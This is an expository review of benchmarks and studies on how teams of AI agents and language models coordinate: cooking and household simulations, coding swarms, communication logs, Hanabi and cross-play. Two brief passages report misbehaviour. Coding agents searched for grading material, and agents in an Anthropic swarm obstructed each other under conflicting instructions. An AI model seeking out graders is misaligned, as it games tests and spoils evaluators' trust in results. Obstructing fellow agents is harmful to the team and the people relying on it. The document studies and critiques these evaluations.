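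Verifier corrections are a particular problem for success rates. In the original benchmark, too, a program rejects invalid actions, explains the error and lets the model try again. A team that finishes after ten corrections gets the same outcome score as one that needed none, but would do much worse in a setting where mistakes can't be undone. Redundant actions are harder to judge. If Alice has nothing else to do, putting a spare onion on the counter wastes almost nothing and may be useful later. An audit of this kind needs to measure the time or resources the team lost, as well as the number of redundant steps.

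The agents that Biswas and colleagues studied also earned high scores but relied little on each other. The finding about language models is more worrying because these teams wasted the effort they put into collaborating.

### Four kinds of coordination in CoCoBench

Cooking a dish together takes several kinds of coordination, and a team may be good at one and bad at another. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) separates four of them, using 897 household tasks for teams of two to four simulated robots. Each task focuses on one kind and has a success rate and its own score from 0 to 1, which is calculated from the record of the run.

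| Kind of coordination | Example | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work | Put away a potato and a lettuce, and turn off the light | Reference time ÷ time taken, capped at 1 |
| Keeping to an order | Fill a cabinet and close it only once everything is inside | 1 − (violations ÷ relevant operations), halved if the run contained an illegal step |
| Sharing a tool | Slice several foods with one knife | (1 − collisions ÷ attempts to use the tool) × (reference time ÷ steps taken, capped at 1) |
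| Handing things over | Move objects to a desk by way of a side table | 1 − (overflows + waits at an empty table) ÷ successful handoffs, with a minimum of 0 |

If a relay team completes four handoffs and waits once at an empty side table, it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The ordering score penalizes a mistake much more heavily. A team that breaks one precondition in ten operations, for instance by trying to put an apple in a closed cabinet, scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, even if it then opens the cabinet and finishes the job.

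The next table gives the success rate, rounded to a whole percentage, and then the coordination score for six of the 11 models tested.

| | Dividing work | Keeping to an order | Sharing a tool | Handing things over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57% / 0.63 | 90% / 0.96 | 97% / 1.00 | 94% / 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% / 0.50 | 95% / 1.00 | 94% / 0.99 | 86% / 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% / 0.48 | 47% / 0.71 | 76% / 0.93 | 41% / 0.70 |
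| Kimi-K2.6 | 72% / 0.64 | 4% / 0.44 | 93% / 0.99 | 62% / 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95% / 0.91 | 5% / 0.45 | 1% / 0.73 | 0% / 0.18 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-16B | 80% / 0.89 | 38% / 0.64 | 2% / 0.86 | 1% / 0.44 |

The strongest models had nearly solved three of the four kinds of task. The exception was dividing work, where a small Qwen model with 8 billion parameters beat both GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. Such tasks don't strictly require teamwork, since one robot could do several of the chores itself, and the large commercial models generally failed because they stopped before the goal was complete or ran out of steps. The result is therefore weak evidence that Opus is worse at delegating than the Qwen model.

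Claude Haiku 4.5 often completed tasks without coordinating well. It completed 89.4% of the tasks that called for dividing work but had a coordination score of 0.48. Its teams typically took about twice as long as the reference schedule, as you would expect if one robot did most of the chores while the others waited. Across all four kinds of task, Haiku completed 63.1% of tasks but followed a legal plan throughout in only 47.2% of runs, so in at least 15.9% of runs the team broke a rule before reaching the goal.

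Cosmos3-Nano-16B, a model for robots, has the opposite pattern with shared tools, succeeding 1.7% of the time with a coordination score of 0.86. Chen and colleagues explain that a team can coordinate well in the steps it takes and still not finish. The formula can also give a high score to a team that does very little. A team that picked up the knife once and then gave up would have no collisions and a short run, so it would get a perfect score of 1. Cosmos took the fewest steps of any model, about 12 per task, and when it failed it had completed only a quarter of the goal on average. Much of its 0.86 may come from having few chances to collide. Reporting how many times each team used the tool would make the score easier to interpret. *AgentWorld*'s measure has the reverse problem, because it gives every failed task zero even if the team coordinated well.

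Chen and colleagues also tested whether the four scores measure different abilities. They applied all four formulas to GPT-5.6-sol's runs and found correlations between −0.10 and 0.16, which they take as evidence that the scores are largely independent. This is limited evidence because GPT-5.6-sol was close to perfect on three of the four kinds, and low correlations are likely when scores barely vary. The differences between models are more convincing. Kimi-K2.6 shares a knife almost perfectly but can hardly ever fill a cabinet in the right order, so averaging its scores over the four kinds would hide a serious weakness.

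Another limitation of the main results is that a single model sees what all the robots see and chooses the next action for one robot at a time. No robot has private information or has to guess what another will do. The table is therefore a useful measure of how well a model plans for a team, but not of how well it works as a member of one.

Chen and colleagues tested separate agents, each with only its own view and history, on 240 of the tasks with four models. These agents succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the central planner. Letting them broadcast messages raised their success rate to 39.6%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. Average coordination scores changed less, from 0.69 with a central planner to 0.63 without one. The difficulty was evidently in planning rather than seeing, since removing the robots' camera images did not lower success. The menu of possible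 actions already named the relevant objects.

### Good plans that nobody listed

The scores in *Collab-Overcooked* depend on the reference trajectories, so a cook that follows a good plan missing from the list will lose points. The recipe for baked pumpkin soup has one reference, in which Alice chops the pumpkin, puts the slices on the counter and then fetches a dish. Alice could apparently put the dish on the counter first, since it has room for three objects, although Sun and colleagues say there is only one route. The soup would be ready slightly later, but her actions would match only the first five of the seven in the reference, giving a TES of 0.71, and fetching the dish would count as a useless step. A small deduction for the delay would be fair, but this one is too large.

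The same rule can penalise a helpful partner. Suppose Alice notices that every recipe ends with a dish and puts one out before Bob asks. This may still raise Alice's TES if she does it at the right moment, but it gives the initiating score no useful request to count and the responding score no response. A pair that worked so well together that they rarely needed to talk could score badly on both.

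The human results suggest that something like this happens in practice. At level 6, people with 20 seconds per step completed all ten dishes, yet their initiating score was 87.5% and their responding score 90.5%. They could not have finished without every necessary contribution from Alice's side of the kitchen, so they must have lost points for something else, such as repeated requests, help that nobody had asked for, or an order of work that wasn't on the list. Only some of these are real inefficiencies, and the scores don't distinguish them from the rest.

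Sun and colleagues reply that their tasks are narrow enough for them to list the solutions. Every recipe is a fixed process with a clear end, and where two ingredients can be prepared in either order, they include both orders. This defence is reasonable for most of the recipes. Three vegetables prepared one after another allow only six orders. If each vegetable took four steps and a cook could switch freely between them, there would be 34,650 possible sequences, but a cook with one chopping board can't use most of them. However, the researchers designed the references to use as few actions as possible, so even a complete list would leave out slightly slower plans that also work.

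*Collab-Overcooked* also acknowledges that in more complex environments nobody could list every solution, and that using a few representative ones would bias the scores. Other versions of Overcooked are already less constrained. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) used one in which many joint plans earned similar rewards, so success depended partly on whether the two agents settled on the same plan. *Collab-Overcooked* largely removes that problem by giving one cook the recipe and fixing who can do what. Its agents rarely have to negotiate a division of labour or revise a plan because the order has changed, both of which are common reasons teams need to coordinate.

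CoCoBench relies less on references. Two of its scores use only the length of a reference plan, so a team can take a different, equally quick route without penalty. The other two count events such as violations and waits. But the researchers checked only the references for dividing work to make sure they were the shortest possible plans. If a reference for sharing a knife is longer than necessary, a slow team can still get full marks.

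In a simulated kitchen, an evaluator could replace the list with a planning program that works out the fewest steps needed to finish from any situation. An action would count as useful if it reduced that number, even if nobody had requested it or thought of the plan in advance. Alice would then get credit for putting the dish out early. This method would be slower to compute, and it would only work where a program can solve the task. For open-ended work such as writing software, evaluators need measures they can compute from logs without a reference solution.

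## What do records of messages, files and actions show about a team?

The software that runs a team of agents can log every message they send and every file they read or change. Evaluators can analyse these logs without a list of good solutions, which they would need to score the team against reference trajectories. Logs also record events that can't be seen in the finished work, such as two agents doing the same job. The hard part is deciding which patterns in the logs are evidence of good coordination.

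### A run as a network

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Giuseppe Destefanis and Tomaso Aste represent each run of a coding team as a temporal network, in which the nodes are agents and files and each link between them has a time. A message is a link from one agent to another, a write is a link from an agent to a file, and a read is a link from a file to an agent. Each link also has a size and an estimated token count.

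For example, in a small run with four agents, the first sends two messages. The second writes a specification to a file, and two agents read it. The third and fourth exchange two messages to agree on how their parts fit together, and the fourth writes the finished program. This gives eight links, four of them messages. A network that left out files would not show that the specification had reached anyone. It would also hide an important difference in effort, since one write can inform the whole team while a message to a named agent reaches only that agent.

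The network does not include what the messages say, and it misses files that agents open through the command line.

Destefanis and Aste collected 1,902 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and graded every finished program with a fixed set of tests. They used two kinds of task. In the distributed task, they split the specification of one function into four parts and divided these among the agents without telling them who held what. In the chained task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree with its neighbours on what to pass along. Teams had up to eight agents, or up to 16 on a longer chain. In some teams, the prompt made one agent the coordinator. They also varied whether agents were forbidden, allowed or required to coordinate through shared files.

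### Introductions, shared files and a coordinator in name only

The table shows how messaging grew with team size on the distributed task. Each row covers ten runs, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Agents | Successful runs | Messages per run | Possible sender–recipient pairs | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 6.1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 28.5 | 12 | 2.4 |
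| 8 | 10 of 10 | 71.3 | 56 | 1.3 |

All 30 teams succeeded, so an outcome metric would not distinguish them. As teams grew from two agents to eight, messages rose about 12-fold while possible pairs rose 28-fold, so each pair exchanged fewer messages. Much of the growth came from an early burst of first contacts. In one set of runs, 90% of the pairs that ever exchanged a message had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. Destefanis and Aste call these contacts introductions, although they inferred this from the timing and did not check the messages' content. On the longest chain, teams of 16 sent about as many messages per run (46.8) as teams of eight (47.0), because the larger teams mostly broadcast to everyone at once.

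In the eight-agent teams on the distributed task, the four agents that held no part of the specification sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. An evaluator who treated messages as a sign of contribution would have ranked these four above the agents that held the specification.

Requiring teams to coordinate through shared files cut output tokens by about 42% on the distributed task with eight agents, because one file write replaced many messages. On the chained task, the same rule raised output tokens by about 10%. Those agents already passed their work along in files, so the rule only added overhead.

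Naming a coordinator did not concentrate messages on that agent or consistently improve success rates, even when two agents held contradictory rules and somebody had to decide between them. Among four-agent teams with this conflict and optional files, those with a coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and those without one in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result is about a title in a prompt, but agents with real control over a team can help or hurt its performance. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced a team's shared forum with a manager that assigned all the work and collected all the reports. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both teams of equals and agents working separately. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through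 it.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that a lead agent with workers did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The timing of delegation mattered more than the amount. A lead that used workers only to explore the problem and plan, before any agent wrote code, did as well as one that delegated at every stage, with less than half as many delegation calls. Samway and colleagues compared their teams with single agents, not with teams of equals, so their result is compatible with Wang and colleagues'.

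### The rounding rule that nobody owned

Destefanis and Aste also describe a failure that would be hard to diagnose from the finished code. The task was an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten runs, always at the boundary between step 7, which calculates tax, and step 8, which formats the invoice.

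The problem was whether to round at each step or once at the end. The specification answered this by saying that step 7 should pass on the tax unrounded and step 8 should round every figure. In the smaller teams one agent was responsible for both steps, but in the larger teams the instructions went to different agents, and neither was responsible for making the steps fit together. All ten failed teams discussed rounding without settling it, and they sent more messages than the teams of four.

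The identical failure in every run is strong evidence that the boundary between steps 7 and 8 caused it. The network alone would not have been enough to tell which boundary was responsible, because a chain of eight agents has seven and only one caused the failures. Destefanis and Aste needed the specification and the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong at that boundary. A direct test would be to give steps 7 and 8 to one agent, leave the other steps with separate agents, and see whether the failures disappear.

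The networks did not predict a team's success well. Teams that sent more messages failed more often, perhaps because struggling teams have more to discuss, but associations like this explained only about a tenth of the variation in results.

### Recording the same team twice

Destefanis and Aste collected two sets of runs from teams without a coordinator, using the same model and identical prompts. The two sets agreed closely on the chained task, where none of 27 matched configurations differed significantly in the number of messages after correction for multiple comparisons. On the distributed task, 13 of the 27 differed significantly. In the most extreme case, teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in one set and 2.0 in the other.

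The distributed task gives agents more freedom to organise themselves, which may be why its results were less stable. An evaluator who tested one model in the first collection and another in the second could have reported a fifteenfold difference between two models that behave identically. Ten repetitions in a single session would not have revealed the mistake, so evaluators also need to repeat the whole session.

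Agents also often searched for grading material, so Destefanis and Aste reran key conditions in a sealed setting. These 244 further runs gave the same results for coordinators and shared files.

### Which actions led to success?

Messages and files show who could have influenced whom, but not whose actions helped. In their online role-playing game, AgentWorld, Shu and colleagues try to measure the share of a team's actions that contributed to its success, a score they call Causal Collaboration Effectiveness. Failed tasks score zero, so the average score largely follows the success rate. The highest success rate was 52%, for Gemini 3 Flash.

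In one task, three agents have to make a magic staff. A lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard combines five sticks with a bead. To score a run, a language model first marks the action that directly achieved the goal, in this case crafting the staff. It then works backwards through the log, one round at a time, and marks every action that enabled an action it has already marked, such as making the sticks or handing over the logs they were made from. It also marks moves to a necessary place and messages that helped the agents coordinate. The score is the share of actions that contributed, which in the example run is 12 of 27, or 0.44.

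The judge is told to include any action that was even somewhat helpful, so Shu and colleagues describe the score as an upper limit on the share of useful actions. But a low score does not always mean that a team wasted effort, because every agent has to act in every round, even when it can only wait. Suppose three agents take turns over nine rounds, each doing three rounds of necessary work while the others wait. If the judge doesn't count waiting as helpful, 9 of the 27 actions contribute and the score is 0.33. A team in which one agent did all nine rounds of work while the other two idled would get the same score.

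Shu and colleagues interpret a score of about one divided by the number of agents as a sign that only one agent contributed, which would be wrong for the relay. Another of their measures, the share of each agent's own actions that contributed, would distinguish the two teams. It would be 0.33 for every agent in the relay, but in the other team it would be 1 for one agent and 0 for the other two.

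The judgments are fairly consistent. A person who labelled 84 actions agreed with the judge on 69 of them, and three judge models ranked the four tested models in the same order. But this consistency doesn't show that the marked actions were necessary. Since the game is a simulation, researchers could check a sample by replaying runs without a marked action and seeing how often the team still succeeds.

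A simpler test is to remove communication. Gemini teams that could not send messages succeeded in 22.9% of tasks, and a single agent that held all the roles and items succeeded in 28.6%. Shu and colleagues compare these figures with the 52% for ordinary teams, but the two percentages are consistent with a subset of 35 tasks, on which ordinary teams scored 54.3%. If they come from that subset, teams without messages solved 8 tasks, the single agent solved 10 and ordinary teams solved 19, so being able to communicate helped a great deal.

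GPT-5 Mini sent more messages per task than Gemini (44 versus 11) but succeeded in fewer tasks (36% versus 52%). Shu and colleagues classified 61 communication errors in Gemini's runs. The largest group, with 23 errors, was outdated or redundant messages, such as asking for sticks after the staff was finished.

### Merged code and shared code

An obvious way to measure a software team is to count how much of its work reaches the shared version of the code. An agent proposes its changes in a pull request, and merging the request adds them to the shared code. Anthropic used this measure on swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository.

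Anthropic's second measure, code sharing, is the average share of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much the agent contributed to each file. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 20 of the 100 lines in another. Others wrote 10% of the first file and 80% of the second, so the agent's score is (90 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.8) / 110, or 0.23. An agent scores zero if no other agent worked on any of its files.

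The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both left most of them open. Anthropic says that the requests often conflicted and that the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because the typical agent hardly touched other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively high level of code sharing.

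Merge rate alone therefore makes Opus 4.8 appear to have solved a problem that it mostly avoided. Code sharing alone would be just as misleading, because agents that constantly overwrite each other's work can score highly on it. A low code-sharing score can even reflect good planning, since human programmers often divide a project so that people can work on separate files. This is a failure only if the parts don't fit together.

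Here they apparently didn't fit together well enough for any of the models. All the games were bad, with inscrutable interfaces, and ran at speeds unsuitable for people. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed a chief executive made little difference. Even Sonnet 5's good results on both measures are therefore weak evidence that it can coordinate a large project. Neither measure would show whether agents were trying to obstruct each other, as they did when Anthropic gave them conflicting instructions.

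Two agents' changes can also merge without conflict and still not work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible, but building them often meant changing the same code. The researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Exchanging messages substantially reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of late 2025, succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

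A merge conflict arises when two agents make clashing edits to the same part of a file. Agents can avoid merge conflicts by agreeing on who edits which lines, but they can still make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do, as the agents in the invoice task did about rounding.

Pull requests also omit work that agents discard before proposing it. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) recorded how coding agents claimed and divided tasks. The records showed repeated work and conflicting edits, some of which did not appear in the pull request history. The recording system also let agents see what others had claimed. With this system, the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%.

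### Communication or extra attempts?

Even a detailed log may not show whether communication improved the result. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), for instance, recorded what agents posted and retrieved, but not whether they used what they retrieved. A team may also beat a single agent just by making more attempts, so the fair comparison is with the same number of agents that cannot communicate.

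Researchers at UC Berkeley and Microsoft made this comparison in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. These games are easy for newer models, so the researchers chose one that still had room to improve. Teammates had no assigned roles and shared their findings through a common log and files.

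To calculate how well independent agents would do, Park and colleagues ran one agent 64 times on each game. On one game, FT09, it succeeded 6 times. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the chance that three of those 64 runs include at least one success is

1 − C(58, 3) / C(64, 3) = 0.26

Teams of three solved the same game 90% of the time. The next table gives the average over all 25 games.

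| Number of agents | Communicating team | Same number of independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

The last column is less reliable than it looks. Teams of five solved only four of the games, and the reported rates imply that single agents solved two of those only once each in 64 runs. For each of these two games, a random selection of 33 runs includes the one success about half the time, so the figure of 33 depends heavily on those two successes. The result for another game, LP85, is more convincing because single agents never solved it in 64 runs, while teams of five solved it in 65% of 20 runs.

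By the end, the teams had used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. The extra tokens can't explain the teams' whole advantage, since the 33 independent agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five they matched. But communication itself uses tokens, and independent agents led in the early stages. In the two games where Park and colleagues gave each teammate only a fifth of the usual number of moves, the team did worse than one agent with the full number.

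Park and colleagues explain the advantage as a relay. Suppose a problem has two stages. Agent A would need 2 hours for the first and 8 for the second, and agent B would need 7 and 3. Working separately, each takes 10 hours. If they share results, B can start the second stage from A's solution to the first, and they finish in 2 + 3 = 5 hours. In general, if Xᵢⱼ is the time that agent i needs for stage j, then

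independent time = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

team time = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

In this model, the team never takes longer, and with only one stage the two times are equal. The model assumes that agents can recognise real progress and pass it on without losing any time.

The log of another task contains such a relay. Three agents were writing a program to pack irregular pieces into a box. One proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its version was slow and hardly raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to be useful. A third then extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. The team's final score was 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone. The log shows that agents used what their teammates told them, but the researchers picked this run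 because it was the most successful of 20 team runs.

Communication did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Pairs that communicated solved 60.7%, while independent pairs solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either agent succeeded. The official test runs only after the agents finish, so they often can't tell which partial solution is worth adopting. The comparison also favours the independent pairs, because they submit two solutions and get credit for the better one, while a team submits one. In everyday use, someone would have to choose between the two solutions.

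Park and colleagues' experiments don't fully isolate the effect of sharing findings. The researchers also told each teammate to claim a different approach, which could help even if nobody shared a result. Comparing the teams with independent agents that were assigned different approaches in advance would separate the two effects.

A fair comparison between a team and independent agents also requires that both search the same area. In a further experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the swarm found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods needed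 about the same number of tokens per flaw. The swarm's overall advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to search.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that communication helps on a fairly wide range of tasks when agents can check their own progress, though the benefit has limits. They gave teams of ten agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code or formalising a proof, and a scoring program they could use at any time. On 8 of the tasks, the average team did better than the best of ten independent agents. Posts on the teams' forums show agents adopting each other's work. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

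Such copying spreads good solutions quickly but can leave everyone working on the same idea. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64, and the best of ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Part of the smaller teams' advantage again comes from having ten chances to do unusually well. The scaffold may also have contributed, because the forum's index in the teams of 64 and 100 listed only the newest and unread posts, which would have made older discoveries harder to find.

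## Can agents coordinate without messages, or with partners they have never met?

Messages take time and tokens, and some teams can't exchange them, because robots can lose their connection and agents from different developers may have no common channel. The agents then need tacit coordination, which means making compatible choices without exchanging messages about them. This is hardest with an unfamiliar partner, because the two have no shared habits.

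### Focal points

Suppose two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they choose the same one. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. In practice many people choose 1, 50 or 100, and two people who chose randomly among those three would match a third of the time. Every match wins the same prize, so the payoffs don't explain why people prefer these numbers. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point.

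Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether the same options stand out to language models. They reused 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured success by the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer:

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

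Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If 6 of 10 players choose one option and the other 4 choose another, the index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.47.

When asked only to pick an answer, the models (mostly open ones from 2024 and 2025) matched each other more often than people did. People caught up with the models on the Amsterdam questions when asked to coordinate, and did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Longer reasoning didn't help the models. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't work as a focal point if the partner sees the list in a different order. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models to the human level or above, but asking for the most salient option had little effect.

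### Self-play and cross-play

Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without joint training or agreed conventions. Researchers test it by comparing how well an agent plays with a copy of itself (self-play) and with a separately made partner (cross-play). Self-play is also a common training method, and it tends to produce private conventions.

Suppose three developers each train a pair of cooks for the divided kitchen. In pair A, the stove cook stands at the left end of the counter when it needs an onion and at the right end when it needs a dish. In pair B, these positions are swapped. In pair C, the stove cook waits at the counter when it needs an onion and walks away when it needs a dish. The scores below are invented.

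| | Pantry cook A | Pantry cook B | Pantry cook C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove cook A | 95 | 10 | 20 |
| Stove cook B | 15 | 90 | 5 |
| Stove cook C | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 95. The other six cells average 15. Every pair would look excellent in an ordinary test, but no cook would be much use to a partner from another pair.

### Hanabi and other-play

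Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, the card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Bard and colleagues proposed it as a challenge for AI in 2020. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5 in each colour. In the two-player game each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- play a card, which must be the next number in its colour
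- discard a card and draw another
- give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand

The team starts with eight hints and regains one by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game. A perfect score is 25.

Hanabi players get too few hints to describe every card, so good players give hints extra meaning. For example, a pair might agree that a hint about one card means "play this now". Such conventions raise the pair's scores but fail badly with partners who don't know them, which makes Hanabi a good test of zero-shot coordination, or coordination with new partners.

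Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play in 2020 to discourage arbitrary conventions. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain it with two players who must pick the same card out of five. In ordinary self-play training, a pair may learn always to pick green, while a pair from another run learns always to pick purple. In other-play, the training program randomly relabels the game for each player, using only relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. The agents then maximise

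J_OP(π) = E[J(φ¹(π¹), φ²(π²))]

where π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, φ¹ and φ² are the random relabellings, and J is the score.

Suppose two agents score 1 point for matching on any of four cards and 0.9 for matching on the fifth. Self-play training will usually settle on one of the four. Under other-play, a partner's "green" card could be any of those four, so choosing one of them scores only 0.25 on average, while the fifth card reliably scores 0.9. Agents trained with other-play should therefore all choose the fifth card, and they will match even if they have never met.

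But if all five cards have the same reward, no strategy under other-play gets the agents to pick the same card more than a fifth of the time. Designers must also know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Benintendi and colleagues address the first problem by letting each agent see where its partner is directing its attention, so that the two can settle on a card during the game. Their method had the best cross-play scores of the methods they compared in the card game and two larger environments. However, it gives the agents a kind of communication channel, since each can see a signal that the other produces.

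### A light that means "cat", or "dog"

Language models have much more knowledge than a program trained from scratch, so we might expect them to recognise when a convention is arbitrary. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also leave the game and collect a point or less.

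If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intends with probability p, signaling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. This is more than the 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. If Bob is a stranger, Alice has no reason to put p above 0.5, so she should remove the wall.

The leading models of late 2025 often failed to coordinate. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 read "on" as the dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. Many of the programs that models wrote for the game relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but reverses them in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

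Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The model now turned the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information. Newer models show no steady improvement. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

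Hayler and colleagues then added an instruction to avoid any convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one. The agents consistently removed the wall. But in games where partners needed to develop a convention as they played, the same instruction made the agents stick to the safe option.

### OvercookedV2 and programs written by language models

A gap between self-play and cross-play can come from unfamiliar situations as well as from clashing conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) showed this in the original cooking game. In one kitchen, agents averaged 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play. A second group also trained only with copies of themselves, but started each game from a situation that had come up between different agents. This group averaged 184 in self-play and 140 in cross-play. Much of the original gap therefore arose because a partner's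 slightly different movements led the agents into situations they had never practised. Some of the gap remained, particularly in another kitchen, where the second group scored 269 in self-play and 198 in cross-play.

OvercookedV2 adds randomness, restricts what the cooks can see and gives some information to only one of them. In the "demonstration" kitchens, a cook that knows the recipe must show it through its actions. The "grounded" kitchens resemble the game with the cat and the dog. In the "test-time" kitchens, no fixed strategy works with every partner, so the cooks must develop a signal while they play.

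Language models have since made large gains on this benchmark. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write a program that plays the game. The models could test and revise the program by having it play with itself, but they were told to make it work with independently written partners. The finished program played without help from the model. The table gives self-play scores, then cross-play scores. Cross-play here pairs programs from separate runs of the same method, and scores can be negative because wrong dishes lose points.

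| Kitchen | Self-play training | Other-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 / 40 | 162 / 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 121 / −9 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
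| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 175 / −11 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

In the grounded kitchens, the language models' programs scored lower in self-play than agents trained through self-play. Lower scores are expected if a team gives up private conventions.

The two studies of language models share two authors and reach nearly opposite conclusions. In Hayler and colleagues' study, older models wrote the programs in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues used newer models that could revise their programs, and found that revision, stronger models and the instructions all mattered. When they asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote programs that did better with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

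Separate runs of one model are hardly strangers, since they share everything the model learned in training. But programs by different models also worked together, and their cross-play scores were higher than the best that earlier methods had achieved between separate runs of the same method. The models may have read about the benchmark, and both Claude models could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could name none and still did well. The models' programs were also compatible in two new kitchens that the researchers designed, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results.

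Hanabi is a harder test because it has bots whose designers did not have these methods in mind. One, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows conventions that human players use.

| Player | With a copy | With another run of the same method | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play training with more random choices | 24.5 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
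| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions in writing | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

In the second row, agents trained with more randomness play almost perfectly with agents from other runs but fail with the bot. They have evidently all learned the same way of playing, which differs from the bot's. Researchers usually measure cross-play by pairing agents from different runs of one method, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can work with outsiders.

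The partners in the last row share a rulebook, so their coordination isn't strictly zero-shot, but it may be closer to how people work with new colleagues. Their score is close to the 21.1 that the bot gets with a copy of itself.

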